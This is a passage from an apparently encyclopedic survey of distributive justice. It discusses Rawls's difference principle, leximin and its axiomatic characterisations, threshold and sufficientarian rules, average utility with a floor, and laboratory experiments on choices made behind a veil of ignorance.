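The philosophers Brian Barry and Allen Buchanan objected to the condition about further gains. They asked why anyone would maximise a minimum that is already satisfactory, and why anyone would care nothing for more. The two questions are hard to answer together. Suppose that 5 is satisfactory and that anything above it matters very little. Then raising the lowest share from 5 to 6 also matters very little, and maximin has no advantage over any other rule that guarantees 5. But if the rise from 5 to 6 is important,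 the larger gains that other options might bring are presumably important too.

Hubin shows that the assumption of indifference requires more than each extra unit being worth somewhat less than the one before. Each increase above the minimum must be worth at least as much as all later increases combined, since otherwise a large enough gain could still justify the risk. He says that most Americans already have more than any reasonable minimum, yet they regard a $5,000 raise as significantly better than a $500 one. The amount needed for indifference would also differ between a scholar and someone whose life plan includes winning the America's Cup. A minimum high enough to make people indifferent to more may be impossible for any society to guarantee, and at a lower minimum the indifference is implausible.

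*A Satisfactory Minimum Conception of Justice* (2013) replies that such criticisms misidentify what the representatives are trying to secure. The satisfactory minimum is not a level of primary goods, and the difference principle does not supply it. This fits Rawls's later explanation, in which the guaranteed level is the whole situation of the least advantaged in a society that realises both principles. On this reading, the scholar and the yachtsman are irrelevant, because what the representatives refuse to risk for extra income is their basic liberties. Rawls added that the value they place on outcomes reflects the needs of free and equal citizens, not people's actual preferences.

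The reply is a good answer to the question of why anyone would care nothing for more than the minimum. People may care a good deal about income and still refuse to trade their freedom of conscience for it. The reply explains less well why the minimum should be as high as possible. If the difference principle does not supply the satisfactory minimum, wanting to secure that minimum gives no direct reason to prefer it to a less demanding rule for income.

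Rawls seems to have accepted this division of labour. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) had already called maximin as a standard of fairness in distribution and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty "two very different things", and he gave reasons for the first that did not depend on the second. He later said that his case would be very weak if it rested on a psychological aversion to uncertainty, as Harsanyi and others had thought it did. When he compared the difference principle with maximising the average above a guaranteed minimum, he did not appeal to the rule for choice under uncertainty.

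### Reciprocity and the claims of those with least

The reciprocity argument starts from equal division. Suppose that a society has a more advantaged group and a less advantaged group, and that higher pay for the first encourages training and effort, so that the economy produces more. The two groups might then receive these shares as the pay differences widen:

| Pay structure | More advantaged | Less advantaged | Total |
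|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Modest differences | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| Difference principle | 24 | 17 | 41 |
| Largest total | 36 | 15 | 51 |
| Best for the more advantaged | 40 | 8 | 48 |

Both groups gain at every step down to the third row. After that, the more advantaged can gain only if the less advantaged lose. Rawls regarded the difference principle as an agreement to stop at that point. He argued that the representatives, since they act for equals, would start from equal shares and accept a departure only on terms acceptable to those who gain least. A person with 15 in the fourth row could object that the rules had left her with 2 less so that people who already had more could have another 12.

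The more advantaged can also complain that, under the difference principle, they forgo 12 so that others can have 2 more. Rawls answered that people do not deserve their place in the distribution of native talents, and that those with more talent have already benefited from it. A just society offers them further rewards for training and using their talents in ways that also help others. He wanted institutions to treat class of origin and luck during life the same way, so that nobody profits from them at the expense of those who have least.

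This idea is attractive, but it does not clearly single out the third row. In the fourth row, the less advantaged have 15, which is 50 percent more than they would have under equal division. If reciprocity means that everyone does better than under equal shares, the largest total satisfies it too. Rawls needs the stronger condition that the better off may not gain by leaving the worse off with less than they would have under another workable arrangement. He admitted that he had not shown this to be the only suitable form of reciprocity. He also wrote that democratic equality requires "something like" the difference principle, which leaves room for close alternatives.

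The Indian example raises another difficulty. Under the third constitution, the British have 140, and the Indians have 5 less than they could have had. The Indians may think the British are gaining at their expense. Rawls can deny this only if reciprocity holds between social positions rather than between particular groups of people. That may be reasonable for a society planning its institutions from the start, but it is harder to explain to a group that will occupy the lowest position for generations.

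Recent work on Rawls has tried to define reciprocity more precisely. Lister (2024), in *Justice and Reciprocity*, argues that it is a condition that limits general duties, not only a fact of human psychology or a duty to return benefits. What people owe to others can therefore depend on whether those others do their part. He thinks this follows naturally from seeing equality as a relation between people. Otsuka (2023), in *Fair Terms of Social Cooperation among Equals*, cites a related passage in which Rawls gives equal respect for persons priority over equality in the distribution of goods. On this account, the difference principle follows from how equals should treat one another, and the pattern of shares is secondary.

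If duties are conditional, a principle for sharing the products of cooperation may not cover people who cannot contribute, and they may be the worst off of all. Lister argues that the conditionality has limits. Some such limit seems necessary if the difference principle is to protect those who are worst off in the ordinary sense.

G. A. Cohen argued that if talented people really accept the difference principle, they should be willing to work just as productively without the extra pay. The less advantaged could then have more than 17, and the inequality in the third row would be unnecessary. Rawls held that the priority of liberty leaves people free to decide what work to do and how hard to work, given the incentives. Lloyd (2025), in *Reciprocity, Self-interest, and Citizen Virtue in Justice as Fairness*, defends Rawls by examining his ideas of advantage and of legitimate ends, along with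 the purpose of the difference principle. The defence has some force, since Rawls meant the principle to regulate institutions and to leave people free to pursue their own aims within them. But people's freedom to choose does not by itself answer Cohen, whose complaint is about what they ought to choose.

### Publicity and stability

Rawls required that citizens know the principles their institutions follow and have good reason to believe that the institutions satisfy them. He also hoped that they could know the general facts supporting the principles and, if they wished, the full justification. This publicity matters because people learn how to regard themselves partly from the rules of their society. In a society that openly follows the difference principle, those with least can see that others' advantages benefit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* also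 connects the second principle with self-respect, on the grounds that people need a guaranteed minimum of income and wealth to maintain their self-respect as equals as well as to pursue their aims.

Public principles also need a measure that citizens can check. Finding the arrangement with the highest average utility requires estimating how much each person gains, and Rawls expected disputes over these estimates to cause mistrust. Income and legal rights are easier to observe, but this advantage is limited. To know whether a tax system satisfies the difference principle, citizens must also know how the poorest would have fared under systems that nobody has tried. Rawls acknowledged that it is far harder to tell whether a society has realised this principle than whether it has secured the basic liberties.

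The stability argument concerns what happens once people have grown up under the principles. Rawls expected the more advantaged to be the most likely to want new terms, because they could gain by moving past the third row and often have the power to do so. He thought they would hold back because they would see themselves as cooperating with equals, recognise how much the existing terms already benefit them, and value the trust that comes from not exploiting every shift in bargaining power. In defending the priority of the basic liberties, he compared this kind of trust with the relationship between a company like Dunkin' Donuts and its franchisees. A company that sets one fair percentage for all franchisees gives up the chance to take more from the most successful. In return, the franchisees know that it will not raise its demands when they prosper.

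Maximising the average would require the less advantaged to accept worse prospects for their whole lives so that people with more could gain. Rawls thought this relies too heavily on sympathy, which he considered a weaker motive than our tendency to respond in kind to how others treat us. The difference principle also requires some people to accept less than they could have had, but those people still have more, so those with least can more easily stay committed to it.

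How far this would work in practice is an empirical question, and Rawls relied on what he called commonsense political sociology. He acknowledged that even the inequalities the difference principle permits might be too large for stability, and he thought the principle might have little support in the public culture of his time. That lack of support would not refute the stability argument, which assumes citizens who have grown up with just institutions. But the argument would be less reassuring about introducing the principle in a society where the better off have learned to expect more.

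## The case for leximin, and how it is related to thresholds

Maximin treats (6, 6, 13) and (6, 6, 20) as equally good because the lowest level in both is 6. Moving from the first to the second gives one person 7 more and harms nobody. The move is an improvement under strong Pareto, and nobody affected has a reason to object. Amartya Sen revised the rule in 1970 by using higher positions to break ties, which gives leximin.

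Rawls stated the same repair as the "lexical difference principle". *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice* (Shenoy and Martin, 1983) sets out his version, which compares representative people from each social position instead of individuals. The refinement matters only when a change benefits some people without affecting the worst off. Rawls expected to need it rarely, because he usually assumed that economic positions are too closely connected for that to happen.

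Comparing two options under leximin takes four steps:

1. List the welfare levels in each option from lowest to highest, ignoring who has which level.
2. Compare the lowest levels. If they differ, the option with the higher one is better.
3. If they are equal, compare the second lowest levels, and keep moving up until two levels differ.
4. If the levels match at every position, the options are equally good.

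Suppose option A gives four people 9, 4, 7 and 12, and option B gives them 4, 30, 8 and 7. Sorted from lowest to highest, the lists are (4, 7, 9, 12) and (4, 7, 8, 30). The first two positions tie, and leximin ranks A higher because 9 is more than 8 at the third. The comparison stops there, so the 30 in B has no effect. A different person is at 4 in each option, but this doesn't change the ranking because leximin compares positions, not individuals.

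Leximin satisfies strong Pareto. If one person gains and nobody loses, no position in the sorted list falls and at least one rises.

### Computing leximin

Sorting is enough when there are only a few options. When there are infinitely many, as in dividing a budget, leximin becomes a series of optimisation problems. The first is to find the highest level z that everyone can reach together. Anyone who cannot rise above z without someone falling below it is then fixed at z, and the second problem is to maximise the lowest level among everyone else. Each round fixes at least one more person's level, so there are never more rounds than people.

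This procedure assumes that any two feasible options can be averaged to give a third. If each person could rise above z in some solution to the first problem, averaging those solutions would put everyone above z, which contradicts the choice of z as the highest common level. So there must be at least one person who stays at z in every solution. With indivisible options, different people may be at the bottom in different solutions, so the calculation has to track how many people are at each level instead of who they are.

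Organisers of citizens' assemblies already use leximin to share out chances of selection. They invite thousands of randomly chosen people, and those who accept form a pool. The organisers then draw a panel from this pool, which must meet quotas for features such as gender, age and education. Some groups volunteer more readily than others, so the quotas usually make equal chances impossible.

For example, a panel of one man and one woman might be drawn from a pool of two men and six women. The women's chances add up to 1, so the lowest can be at most 1/6, and only if all six are equal. Maximin requires only that everyone has at least a 1/6 chance, so it would allow one man a chance of 5/6 and the other 1/6. Leximin also maximises the lower of the men's chances, which gives each man 1/2.

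Real pools allow far too many panels to list. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) start with a small collection of panels and compute the fairest lottery over it. They then repeatedly search for the panel whose addition would improve fairness most, add it, and recompute the lottery. They stop when the most promising panel is already in the collection, because no lottery over any set of panels can then be fairer. The organisers draw one panel from that final lottery.

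Flanigan and colleagues used data from ten real assemblies to compare this algorithm with an earlier one that filled the panel one person at a time. In nine of the ten, the earlier algorithm gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection. Under leximin, the lowest chance was between 26% and 65% of the chance each volunteer would have had without quotas. The largest pool had 1,727 volunteers for 110 places, an average chance of 6.4%. For that pool, leximin raised the lowest chance from at most 0.03% to 2.6%, and the calculation took 67 minutes on a laptop. In the median assembly, 46% of the pool had a lower chance under the earlier algorithm than anyone had under leximin.

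These results show that leximin is practical to compute, but the setting is unusually favourable to it. Chances of selection are easy to compare between people, and they always add up to the number of places on the panel, so raising the lowest chance never reduces the total. Welfare has no such fixed total, so leximin can require others to lose far more than the worst off gain.

### Hammond equity

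Peter Hammond gave leximin its best-known foundation in 1976. His main condition, now called Hammond equity, applies when two outcomes differ for only two people. Suppose the second outcome gives more to the person who is worse off in the first and less to the other, without making the first person better off than the other. Hammond equity then requires the second outcome to be at least as good, however small the gain and however large the loss. For example, (3, 4) must be at least as good as (2, 40). The Pigou-Dalton principle applies only when the gain equals the loss, as in a move from (2, 40) to (3, 39).

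Hammond's theorem also uses anonymity, which makes two outcomes equally good if the only difference is that people have swapped levels. As Nakada and Sakamoto state the theorem, an ordering satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and Hammond equity if and only if it is leximin.

In the proof for two people, anonymity allows us to write each outcome with the lower level first. If the first levels are equal, strong Pareto favours the outcome with the higher second level, as leximin does. If one outcome has a higher first level and its second level is no lower, strong Pareto and leximin both favour that outcome.

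The remaining case is a conflict such as (3, 4) against (2, 40). Hammond equity alone implies only that (3, 4) is at least as good. But it also implies that the intermediate outcome (2.5, 4) is at least as good as (2, 40), and strong Pareto implies that (3, 4) is better than (2.5, 4). So (3, 4) is better than (2, 40). The same steps work for any numbers in the same order, which leaves leximin as the only possible ordering.

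With more people, the argument can deal with one loser at a time. For example, a move from (2, 40, 40) to (3, 4, 4) can be split into two steps, both of which Hammond equity supports. The first, to (2.5, 4, 40), affects only the first two people, and the second, to (3, 4, 4), affects only the first and third. Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, generalised this point. He showed that if welfare levels are unrestricted and irrelevant alternatives must not affect the choice, a society that follows leximin in every two-person conflict must follow it in all conflicts.

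This makes the two-person judgment, which is not obvious, very important. A prioritarian using the Atkinson formula with γ = 2 ranks (2, 40) above (3, 4), because a gain of 1 at the bottom does not make up for a loss of 36. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, use a slightly stronger form of Hammond equity and call it extremist. Someone who rejects leximin's treatment of large losses can reject Hammond equity, so the theorem is more useful for showing where people disagree than for settling the disagreement.

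### The information each rule requires

Another argument for leximin, which does not assume Hammond equity, starts from the possibility that we can tell who is worse off but cannot compare the sizes of people's gains and losses. d'Aspremont and Gevers express such limits as changes to the welfare numbers that should not affect a ranking. If we can compare only levels, the ranking should stay the same when we make the same order-preserving change to everyone's numbers. It should also stay the same when we add a different constant to each person's numbers, if we can compare only gains and losses.

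Options S and M from the earlier example show which rules pass these tests. The threshold remains 10 throughout.

| Change to the numbers | S | M | Larger sum | Smaller shortfall | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 9, 12 | 6, 6, 13 | S | S | M |
| Relabel level 5 as 1 | 1, 9, 12 | 6, 6, 13 | M | M | M |
| Add 5 to the first person's levels | 10, 9, 12 | 11, 6, 13 | S | S | S |
| Add 10 to the second person's levels | 5, 19, 12 | 6, 16, 13 | S | M | M |

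Relabelling welfare levels with new numbers that keep their order can reverse the ranking by sum but not leximin's ranking, because leximin only compares levels. Adding a different constant to each person's welfare can reverse leximin's ranking but not the ranking by sum, which depends only on gains and losses. Either change can reverse the shortfall rule's ranking, because that rule compares levels to identify who is below the threshold and compares gains to add their gaps together. The headcount rule requires less information, since it uses only whether each person has reached the threshold.

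Leximin's modest requirements look like an advantage, but they also explain why it is so extreme. Compare two choices, each between a pair of outcomes:

- (10, 11) or (2, 12), where the worse-off person gains 8 from the first outcome and the other loses 1
- (3, 4) or (2, 40), where the worse-off person gains 1 from the first outcome and the other loses 36

Relabelling 10, 11 and 12 as 3, 4 and 40 turns the first choice into the second. A rule that uses only the order of the levels must therefore give the same result in both. If it favours the worse-off person when the other loses 1, it must also do so when the other loses 36.

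d'Aspremont and Gevers prove the general result. Suppose that an ordering depends only on comparisons of levels and satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and separability. In conflicts of this kind it must either always favour the worse-off person or always favour the better-off one. The second possibility is leximax, which compares the highest levels first. Excluding leximax leaves leximin. Sen, in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*, gives a closely related derivation.

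This is a good argument for leximin only if we cannot compare gains. Anyone who can tell that a loss of 36 is larger than a gain of 1 has a reason to treat the two choices differently. D'Aspremont and Gevers doubted that leximin greatly reduces the information needed. They thought that once we allow comparisons between people at all, it is natural to assume that we can compare both levels and gains. They ended by asking which other rules would then satisfy the remaining axioms.

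Deschamps and Gevers answered this question in 1978. They showed that if an ordering satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and separability, and its rankings stay the same when we multiply everyone's level by the same positive number and add the same constant, then it must be leximin, leximax or weak utilitarianism. Weak utilitarianism ranks the option with the larger sum of levels higher and may break ties in any way. Sakamoto (2024) explains the theorem and gives a simpler proof in *Old and new joint characterizations of leximin and variants of rank-weighted utilitarianism*.

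Two people at levels 0 and 1 illustrate the three possibilities. Under leximin, putting both people at the same level is better than (0, 1) if that level is above 0. Under the sum, the level has to be above 0.5, and under leximax it has to be 1. Sakamoto shows that separability rules out every cut-off in between. Having more information therefore allows the sum as well as leximin and leximax, but no compromise between the sum and leximin.

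The condition about scales excludes threshold views from this list. A threshold fixed at 10 gives that number a special status, so doubling everyone's levels can change who falls below it. The condition also excludes prioritarian formulas that give more weight to the worse off. Nakada and Sakamoto argue that this kind of invariance has no moral significance, and they do not assume it.

### From no threshold to a threshold at every level

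Nakada and Sakamoto's theorem covers societies of at least three people. It requires anonymity, strong Pareto, separability and a mild form of Pigou-Dalton, under which a transfer never makes an outcome worse. They define thresholds by how an ordering ranks outcomes, rather than assuming that a threshold exists, so they can look for thresholds in any rule.

A level θ is a threshold if an outcome where everyone has exactly θ is better than any outcome where one person falls below θ, another rises above it, and everyone else stays at θ, however small the loss or large the gain. Under the shortfall rule with a line at 10, the level 10 passes this test. For example, the rule ranks (10, 10, 10) above (9.99, 1000, 10). The level 12 fails, because the rule adds up welfare above the line and so ranks (11, 14, 12) above (12, 12, 12). No level passes if we rank outcomes by total welfare. Every level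 passes under leximin, because any fall below the common level lowers the minimum.

The definition mentions only people who start at the threshold, but the axioms extend its effect to everyone below. Suppose that 10 is a threshold but that (5, 12, 10) is at least as good as (6, 10, 10). Moving one unit from the third person to the first turns (5, 12, 10) into (6, 12, 9), which is no worse by Pigou-Dalton. So (6, 12, 9) is also at least as good as (6, 10, 10). The first person has 6 in both, so by separability we can ignore that person's level. For the other two people, 12 and 9 must then be at least as good as 10 and 10, which contradicts 10 being a threshold.

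It follows that (6, 10, 10) is better than (5, 12, 10), and the result would be the same if the second person had started at 12,000. Any gain to people below a threshold, however small, takes priority over any loss to people above it, as long as the losers do not fall below it. Nakada and Sakamoto call this property level-oligarchy. The people below the threshold form an oligarchy because their interests come first. Membership depends on a person's level, not their identity, and no single member has a veto.

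The last axiom, restricted continuity, requires an ordering to be continuous between one threshold and the next. An ordering satisfies all five axioms if and only if it belongs to a family that Nakada and Sakamoto call multi-threshold generalised sufficientarianism. Each ordering in this family has thresholds that divide the welfare scale into bands. It ranks outcomes first by how much welfare people have within the lowest band, after applying a function g that rises with welfare and gives no extra weight to the better off within a band. The next band matters only if the first comparison is a tie, and so on upwards.

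In these comparisons, someone above a band counts as being at its upper edge, and someone below it counts as being at its lower edge. Nakada and Sakamoto's printed formula omits people in lower bands from the comparison for higher bands, which can violate strong Pareto when there are several thresholds. But their proof treats these people as being at the threshold they have not passed.

The family includes three kinds of rule:

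- With no threshold, restricted continuity becomes ordinary continuity, and the rule is a generalised utilitarian sum. This may be the plain sum or a prioritarian one.
- With one threshold, the result is the rule that Bossert and colleagues defend, which compares shortfalls first and uses welfare above the line to break ties. Several separate thresholds give sufficientarian rules with several lines.
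- With a dense set of thresholds, meaning that there is one between any two different levels, the rule is leximin.

Adding thresholds to the earlier example shows the progression. Here g leaves welfare levels unchanged, and all five options are available.

| Thresholds | Selected option | Welfare levels |
|---|---|---|
| None | U | 2, 9, 40 |
| 10 | S | 5, 9, 12 |
| 6 and 10 | M | 6, 6, 13 |
| 6, 7 and 10 | L | 6, 7, 7 |

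With a threshold at 6, only M and L have nobody below it. M then ranks first because its shortfalls from 10 total 8, while those in L total 10. Adding a threshold at 7 gives priority to shortfalls between 6 and 7. Two people in M are at 6, compared with one in L, so L now ranks first.

The same comparison shows why a dense set of thresholds always gives leximin. The first person has 6 in both M and L, so separability lets us ignore that person and compare (6, 13) with (7, 7). A dense set contains a threshold between 6 and 7, say 6.5. By the definition of a threshold, (6.5, 6.5) is better than (6, 13), and by strong Pareto (7, 7) is better still. The same argument works for any two sorted lists, because a dense set contains a threshold between the first two levels that differ. The fractions are enough for this, since there is a fraction between any two numbers.

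### Lexical priority at every level

Leximin therefore ranks outcomes as if there were a line at every level. This is surprising because many people think leximin is concerned with relative position and sufficientarianism with absolute levels. Sufficientarians who give absolute priority to people below their line cannot consistently object to leximin merely because it uses absolute priority. They must argue that this priority is justified at some levels and not at others. For example, leximin gives someone at 20 absolute priority over someone at 40, but a sufficientarian view with a single line at 10 does not.

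Defenders of leximin avoid choosing a line, but only by giving every level the role that sufficientarians give to one. If absolute priority seems hard to justify at a carefully chosen line, it is probably harder to justify at a level chosen at random. The theorem gives no basis for choosing a line, because its thresholds have no moral meaning of their own. Nakada and Sakamoto suggest that a poverty index could use the World Bank's three lines, which in 2022 were $2.15, $3.65 and $6.85 a day, but three other numbers would fit the axioms equally well.

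The headcount rule falls outside this family because it violates strong Pareto. But Chambers and Ye point out that it coincides with leximin if welfare can take only the values 0 and 1. In that case, raising the lowest positions in the sorted list is the same as increasing the number of people at 1. The two rankings differ once welfare varies among people who have enough, or among those who do not.

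Within Nakada and Sakamoto's family, the difference between a weighted sum and leximin is how continuous the ordering is. A weighted sum never jumps, a rule with one threshold can jump at that threshold, and leximin can jump anywhere. In the earlier dispute about continuity, someone who gives it up so that people in severe poverty can have absolute priority has a reason to allow jumps at the poverty line, but not yet a reason to allow them among the rich.

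These results all depend on separability, which people who care about inequality itself may reject. Sakamoto considers a rule that adds up four people's levels after multiplying the lowest by 0.7 and each of the others by 0.1. It scores (10, 20, 90, 100) at 28 and (8, 30, 90, 100) at 27.6, so it favours the first outcome. If the last two people instead have 1 and 0 in both outcomes, the scores are 3.1 and 3.9, so it favours the second. Separability forbids this reversal, because the choice does not affect the last two people in either case. But the first person is the worst off only in the first case, so an egalitarian has a natural reason to give that person's loss more weight there. Rank-weighted rules of this kind are continuous and lie between the sum and leximin, without using a threshold.

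## The case for maximising the average above a guaranteed minimum

A threshold can also rule out some options before the rest are compared by total welfare. Average with a floor, which Rawls called the principle of restricted utility, excludes every option that leaves anyone below a set minimum, the floor, and then selects the remaining option with the highest average welfare. With a fixed number of people, that option also has the highest total, so the totals from the five-option example show which option is selected under each floor.

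| Floor | Acceptable options | Selected option | Welfare levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or lower | All five | U | 2, 9, 40 |
| Above 2, up to 3 | H, S, M, L | S | 5, 9, 12 |
| Above 3, up to 5 | S, M, L | S | 5, 9, 12 |
| Above 5, up to 6 | M, L | M | 6, 6, 13 |
| Above 6 | None | None | None |

With a very low floor, the rule gives the same result as the plain sum. With the highest floor any option can meet, 6 here, it becomes maximin with ties broken by the total. As with other threshold rules, a small change can abruptly alter the result. If the floor is 5 and the first person in S falls from 5 to 4.99, S is no longer acceptable and M replaces it.

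When at least one option leaves nobody below the line, average with a floor selects the same option as a shortfall rule that uses total welfare to break ties. The two rules differ when every option leaves someone below the line. If the line is at 10, for example, the shortfall rule still selects S, but average with a floor selects nothing.

A complete version therefore needs a second rule for times of scarcity. In *The Social Safety Net*, Chiong proposes bringing as many people as possible up to a satisfactory minimum, which is the headcount rule. He imagines someone choosing between two options without knowing which of three circumstances will occur. The first option gives 4, 7 or 9, the second gives 5, 6 or 8, and anything below 6.5 is unsatisfactory. Maximin selects the second option because its worst result is 5 rather than 4. Chiong favours the first because it is satisfactory in two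 of the circumstances instead of one.

That is reasonable only if having 4 is not much worse than having 5. With a line at 10, Chiong's fallback selects H from the five options, and so brings back the defects of the headcount rule. Minimising the shortfall seems a better fallback, because it still counts gains to people who will stay below the line.

The main attraction of a floor is that it protects people from disaster without requiring further sacrifices once everyone is safe. In a passage quoted in *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer 1992), the philosopher R. M. Hare compared this to insuring a house against fire. People buy insurance because losing their home with no money for another would be a calamity, but that doesn't mean they should make the worst outcome as good as possible. Hare thought that some of Rawls's arguments for maximin were really arguments for insurance. Unlike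 maximin, a floor permits a small loss to the least advantaged if they would still live acceptably, and in a rich society such a loss might allow a very large gain to others.

### Rawls's objections

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls admitted that this view is much harder to argue against than utilitarianism. The version he considered replaces only the difference principle in his theory, so it protects the religious minority whose freedom was at risk under plain average utility. He later described the view as the strongest rival to his own principles among views that give utility a prominent role.

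His first objection was that nobody had explained how to set the floor or adjust it as conditions change. In the earlier example of pay structures, the difference principle selects the one that gives the more advantaged 24 and the less advantaged 17. Average with a floor selects the same structure if the floor is above 15 and no higher than 17. If the floor is 15 or lower, it selects the structure with the largest total, which gives them 36 and 15. Someone who considers 16 a suitable minimum could therefore be following either principle. If that person also moved the floor whenever the best attainable minimum changed, the difference principle might be guiding the judgment without anyone noticing.

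Rawls thought it would go too far to claim that such a person was using the difference principle, since their judgments might fit some other standard. He made the same complaint about a rule that maximises the average minus some fraction of the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the levels are. Someone has to choose the fraction, and the difference principle could influence that choice too.

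Rawls acknowledged that the objection is not decisive. Every theory relies on intuition at some point, and his complaint was that mixed views may do so too soon. Two principles that agree in one economy can also disagree in another. If growth allowed the less advantaged to have 30, the difference principle would require at least that much, while someone who thought 16 was enough for a decent life could leave the floor where it was.

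Rawls's worry about disputes over average utility also applies to this rule. One way to compare people's welfare is to give each person's worst possible situation a value of 0 and the best a value of 1. Rawls pointed out that a society could then raise its total by educating people to have simple, easily satisfied desires. Other conventions look equally fair and may support different policies. He feared that people in strong social positions would exploit this uncertainty to advance their interests without clearly breaking any rule.

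The third objection is that the rule demands too much of those who stay at the minimum. With a floor of 5, it ranks (5, 5, 100) above (30, 30, 49) because its total is 110 rather than 109. Two people each lose 25 so that the total rises by 1. Rawls considered such a demand extreme. This objection restates the reciprocity argument for the difference principle, and it doesn't depend on how anyone sets the floor.

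### Waldron's defence

Jeremy Waldron answered the first objection in his 1986 article *John Rawls and the Social Minimum* by proposing to set the floor at what people need to lead decent and tolerable lives. Wu (2016), in *John Rawls’ Theory of Justice and Mixed Conception with a Social Minimum*, updates an example that Waldron used to compare the two principles. The figures are yearly incomes.

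| Group | Economy with a social minimum | Economy under the difference principle |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom 20% | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Middle 60% | $60,000 | $50,000 |
| Top 20% | $200,000 | $160,000 |

The average income is $80,000 in the first economy and $68,000 in the second. For each person in the bottom group who gains $10,000 from the difference principle, three people in the middle each lose $10,000 and one at the top loses $40,000. If $20,000 is enough for a decent life, Waldron's principle favours the first economy.

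Waldron based his argument on Rawls's idea of the strains of commitment, which some readers consider the key to Rawls's case against utilitarianism, as *The Strains of Commitment* notes. Under average utility without a floor, the worst-off people in society might be desperately poor. Waldron asked whether they would be unable to keep the agreement because of the poverty itself or because they knew a different arrangement would have given them more. Wu explains that Waldron thought the poverty mattered far more. A floor just above the level at which people stop supporting their institutions would therefore be enough for the representatives to agree in good faith.

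Waldron's account of need supports this claim. People who lack something vital may take it by force or join a violent revolt, which he regarded as a normal human reaction. Institutions that leave many people in such need lose their legitimacy and cannot expect those people to cooperate. This justifies the floor without relying on intuition alone or on the difference principle. Pomona College's *Rawls and a social minimum* adds that, on Waldron's account, Rawls had not explained why avoiding the strains would require the higher minimum that his own principle sets.

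However, need does not give an exact figure for the minimum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Minimum* defines the minimum by what people need for a minimally decent life in their society, and treats the level and kind of resources required as a further question. Even a floor based only on need may have to rise as inequality grows. In an example from Pomona College's *What About a Social Minimum?*, richer people bid up the price of food and housing, so the poor need more money to meet the same needs.

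### Rawls's answer

In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls accepted that Waldron had described a distinct minimum and withdrew his earlier suggestion that the rule might offer no real alternative to the difference principle. He still thought Waldron's standard was vague, but his main reply was that the strains of commitment can become excessive in two ways. People may become resentful and ready to use violence, or they may withdraw into their own social world, cynical about public life and unable to regard society's principles as their own.

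Rawls granted that meeting essential needs prevents the first reaction, but he doubted that it prevents the second. He argued that citizens who think of themselves as free and equal will feel like full members of society only if their minimum is based on an idea of reciprocity. He associated a minimum based on essential needs with the capitalist welfare state, which he contrasted with a property-owning democracy, where many people share the ownership of capital. He also allowed that the two minimums might not be far apart in practice.

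This is a good argument against a low floor, because a person can have food and shelter and still feel that society is run for somebody else. But it does not show that the minimum must be as high as possible. In the example of pay structures, Rawls would need to explain why people with 15 would withdraw from public life when people with 17 would not. A floor high enough for people to take part in society as equals might prevent withdrawal just as well.

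Rawls could answer that the reason for the minimum matters as much as its size. People with 15 might well resent having less so that others can gain, but their complaint would be about unfairness, and the strains of commitment add little to it. So Waldron seems to be right about what people could honestly agree to live under. Rawls's appeal to reciprocity is a separate moral argument, and it will persuade only those who think it wrong for the better off to gain in this way.

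Rawls later softened his position. In his 1995 introduction to the paperback edition of *Political Liberalism*, he still regarded justice as fairness as the most reasonable form of liberalism. But he counted other forms as reasonable too, including one that replaces the difference principle with a principle to improve social well-being while guaranteeing everyone a sufficient level of all-purpose means.

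### Groups choosing behind a veil

Experiments can help show what people would accept without knowing their own position. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, tested whether groups in this situation would agree unanimously and whether they would choose the difference principle. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's book covers 98 experiments with students at the University of Manitoba in Canada, the University of Maryland and Florida State University in the United States, and Warsaw University in Poland.

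Each experiment involved five students, who read about four principles:

- maximising the lowest income, which represented the difference principle
- maximising the average income
- maximising the average income with a floor, at a level the group had to specify
- maximising the average income with a limit on the gap between the highest and lowest incomes

In this sample problem, each row lists the yearly household incomes of five classes, from lowest to highest. The last column gives the average if the classes are the same size.

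| Distribution | Low | Medium low | Medium | Medium high | High | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $13,000 | $24,000 | $27,000 | $32,000 | $21,600 |
| 2 | $13,000 | $17,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 | $28,000 | $20,000 |
| 3 | $14,000 | $16,000 | $21,000 | $24,000 | $31,000 | $21,200 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $16,000 | $19,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $18,200 |

On that assumption, maximising the average selects distribution 1, and maximising the lowest income selects distribution 4. Maximising the average with a floor of $13,000 selects distribution 3, which has a lowest income of $14,000. The poorest class has $1,000 less than in distribution 4, and the average is $3,000 higher.

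The students had to pass a test on the principles before continuing. In the basic version, each student then made four individual choices. After each choice, they drew a slip that randomly assigned them to an income class, and they received $1 for every $10,000 of income. The slip also listed what they would have earned under the other principles.

The group then spent about 25 minutes on average discussing which principle to adopt for a larger payment. Members could propose principles of their own, and they voted by secret ballot. If they agreed on a principle, the experimenters drew a payment schedule that fitted it and assigned each member to a class at random. Otherwise, the experimenters drew from all the schedules. Nobody knew in advance what the schedules contained. In another version, members knew that their income would depend on how well they did at a task, but not that the task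 was correcting spelling mistakes in texts by the sociologist Talcott Parsons.

Of the 83 groups that had to agree unanimously, 76 did. All seven failures were in Poland, where the experimenters had mistakenly asked groups to vote after five minutes. Another five groups decided by majority vote, bringing the total to 81 choices.

| Principle | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Average income with a floor | 63 | 78% |
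| Highest average income | 10 | 12% |
| Average income with a limited range | 7 | 9% |
| Highest lowest income | 1 | 1% |

The floor was the most popular choice at all four universities. In the discussions, students said everyone should have food, shelter and other basics, and several worried that extreme poverty would trap people or increase crime. Students also wanted to reward work and leave room for high earnings. Frohlich and Oppenheimer had expected a result of this kind, citing a 1981 model by Roger Howe and John Roemer which implies that moderately cautious people behind a veil will settle on a floor.

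Agreement on the level of the floor was much weaker.

| Location | Groups | Mean floor | Median floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 10 | $11,272 | $10,500 |
| Manitoba | 13 | $10,269 | $10,500 |
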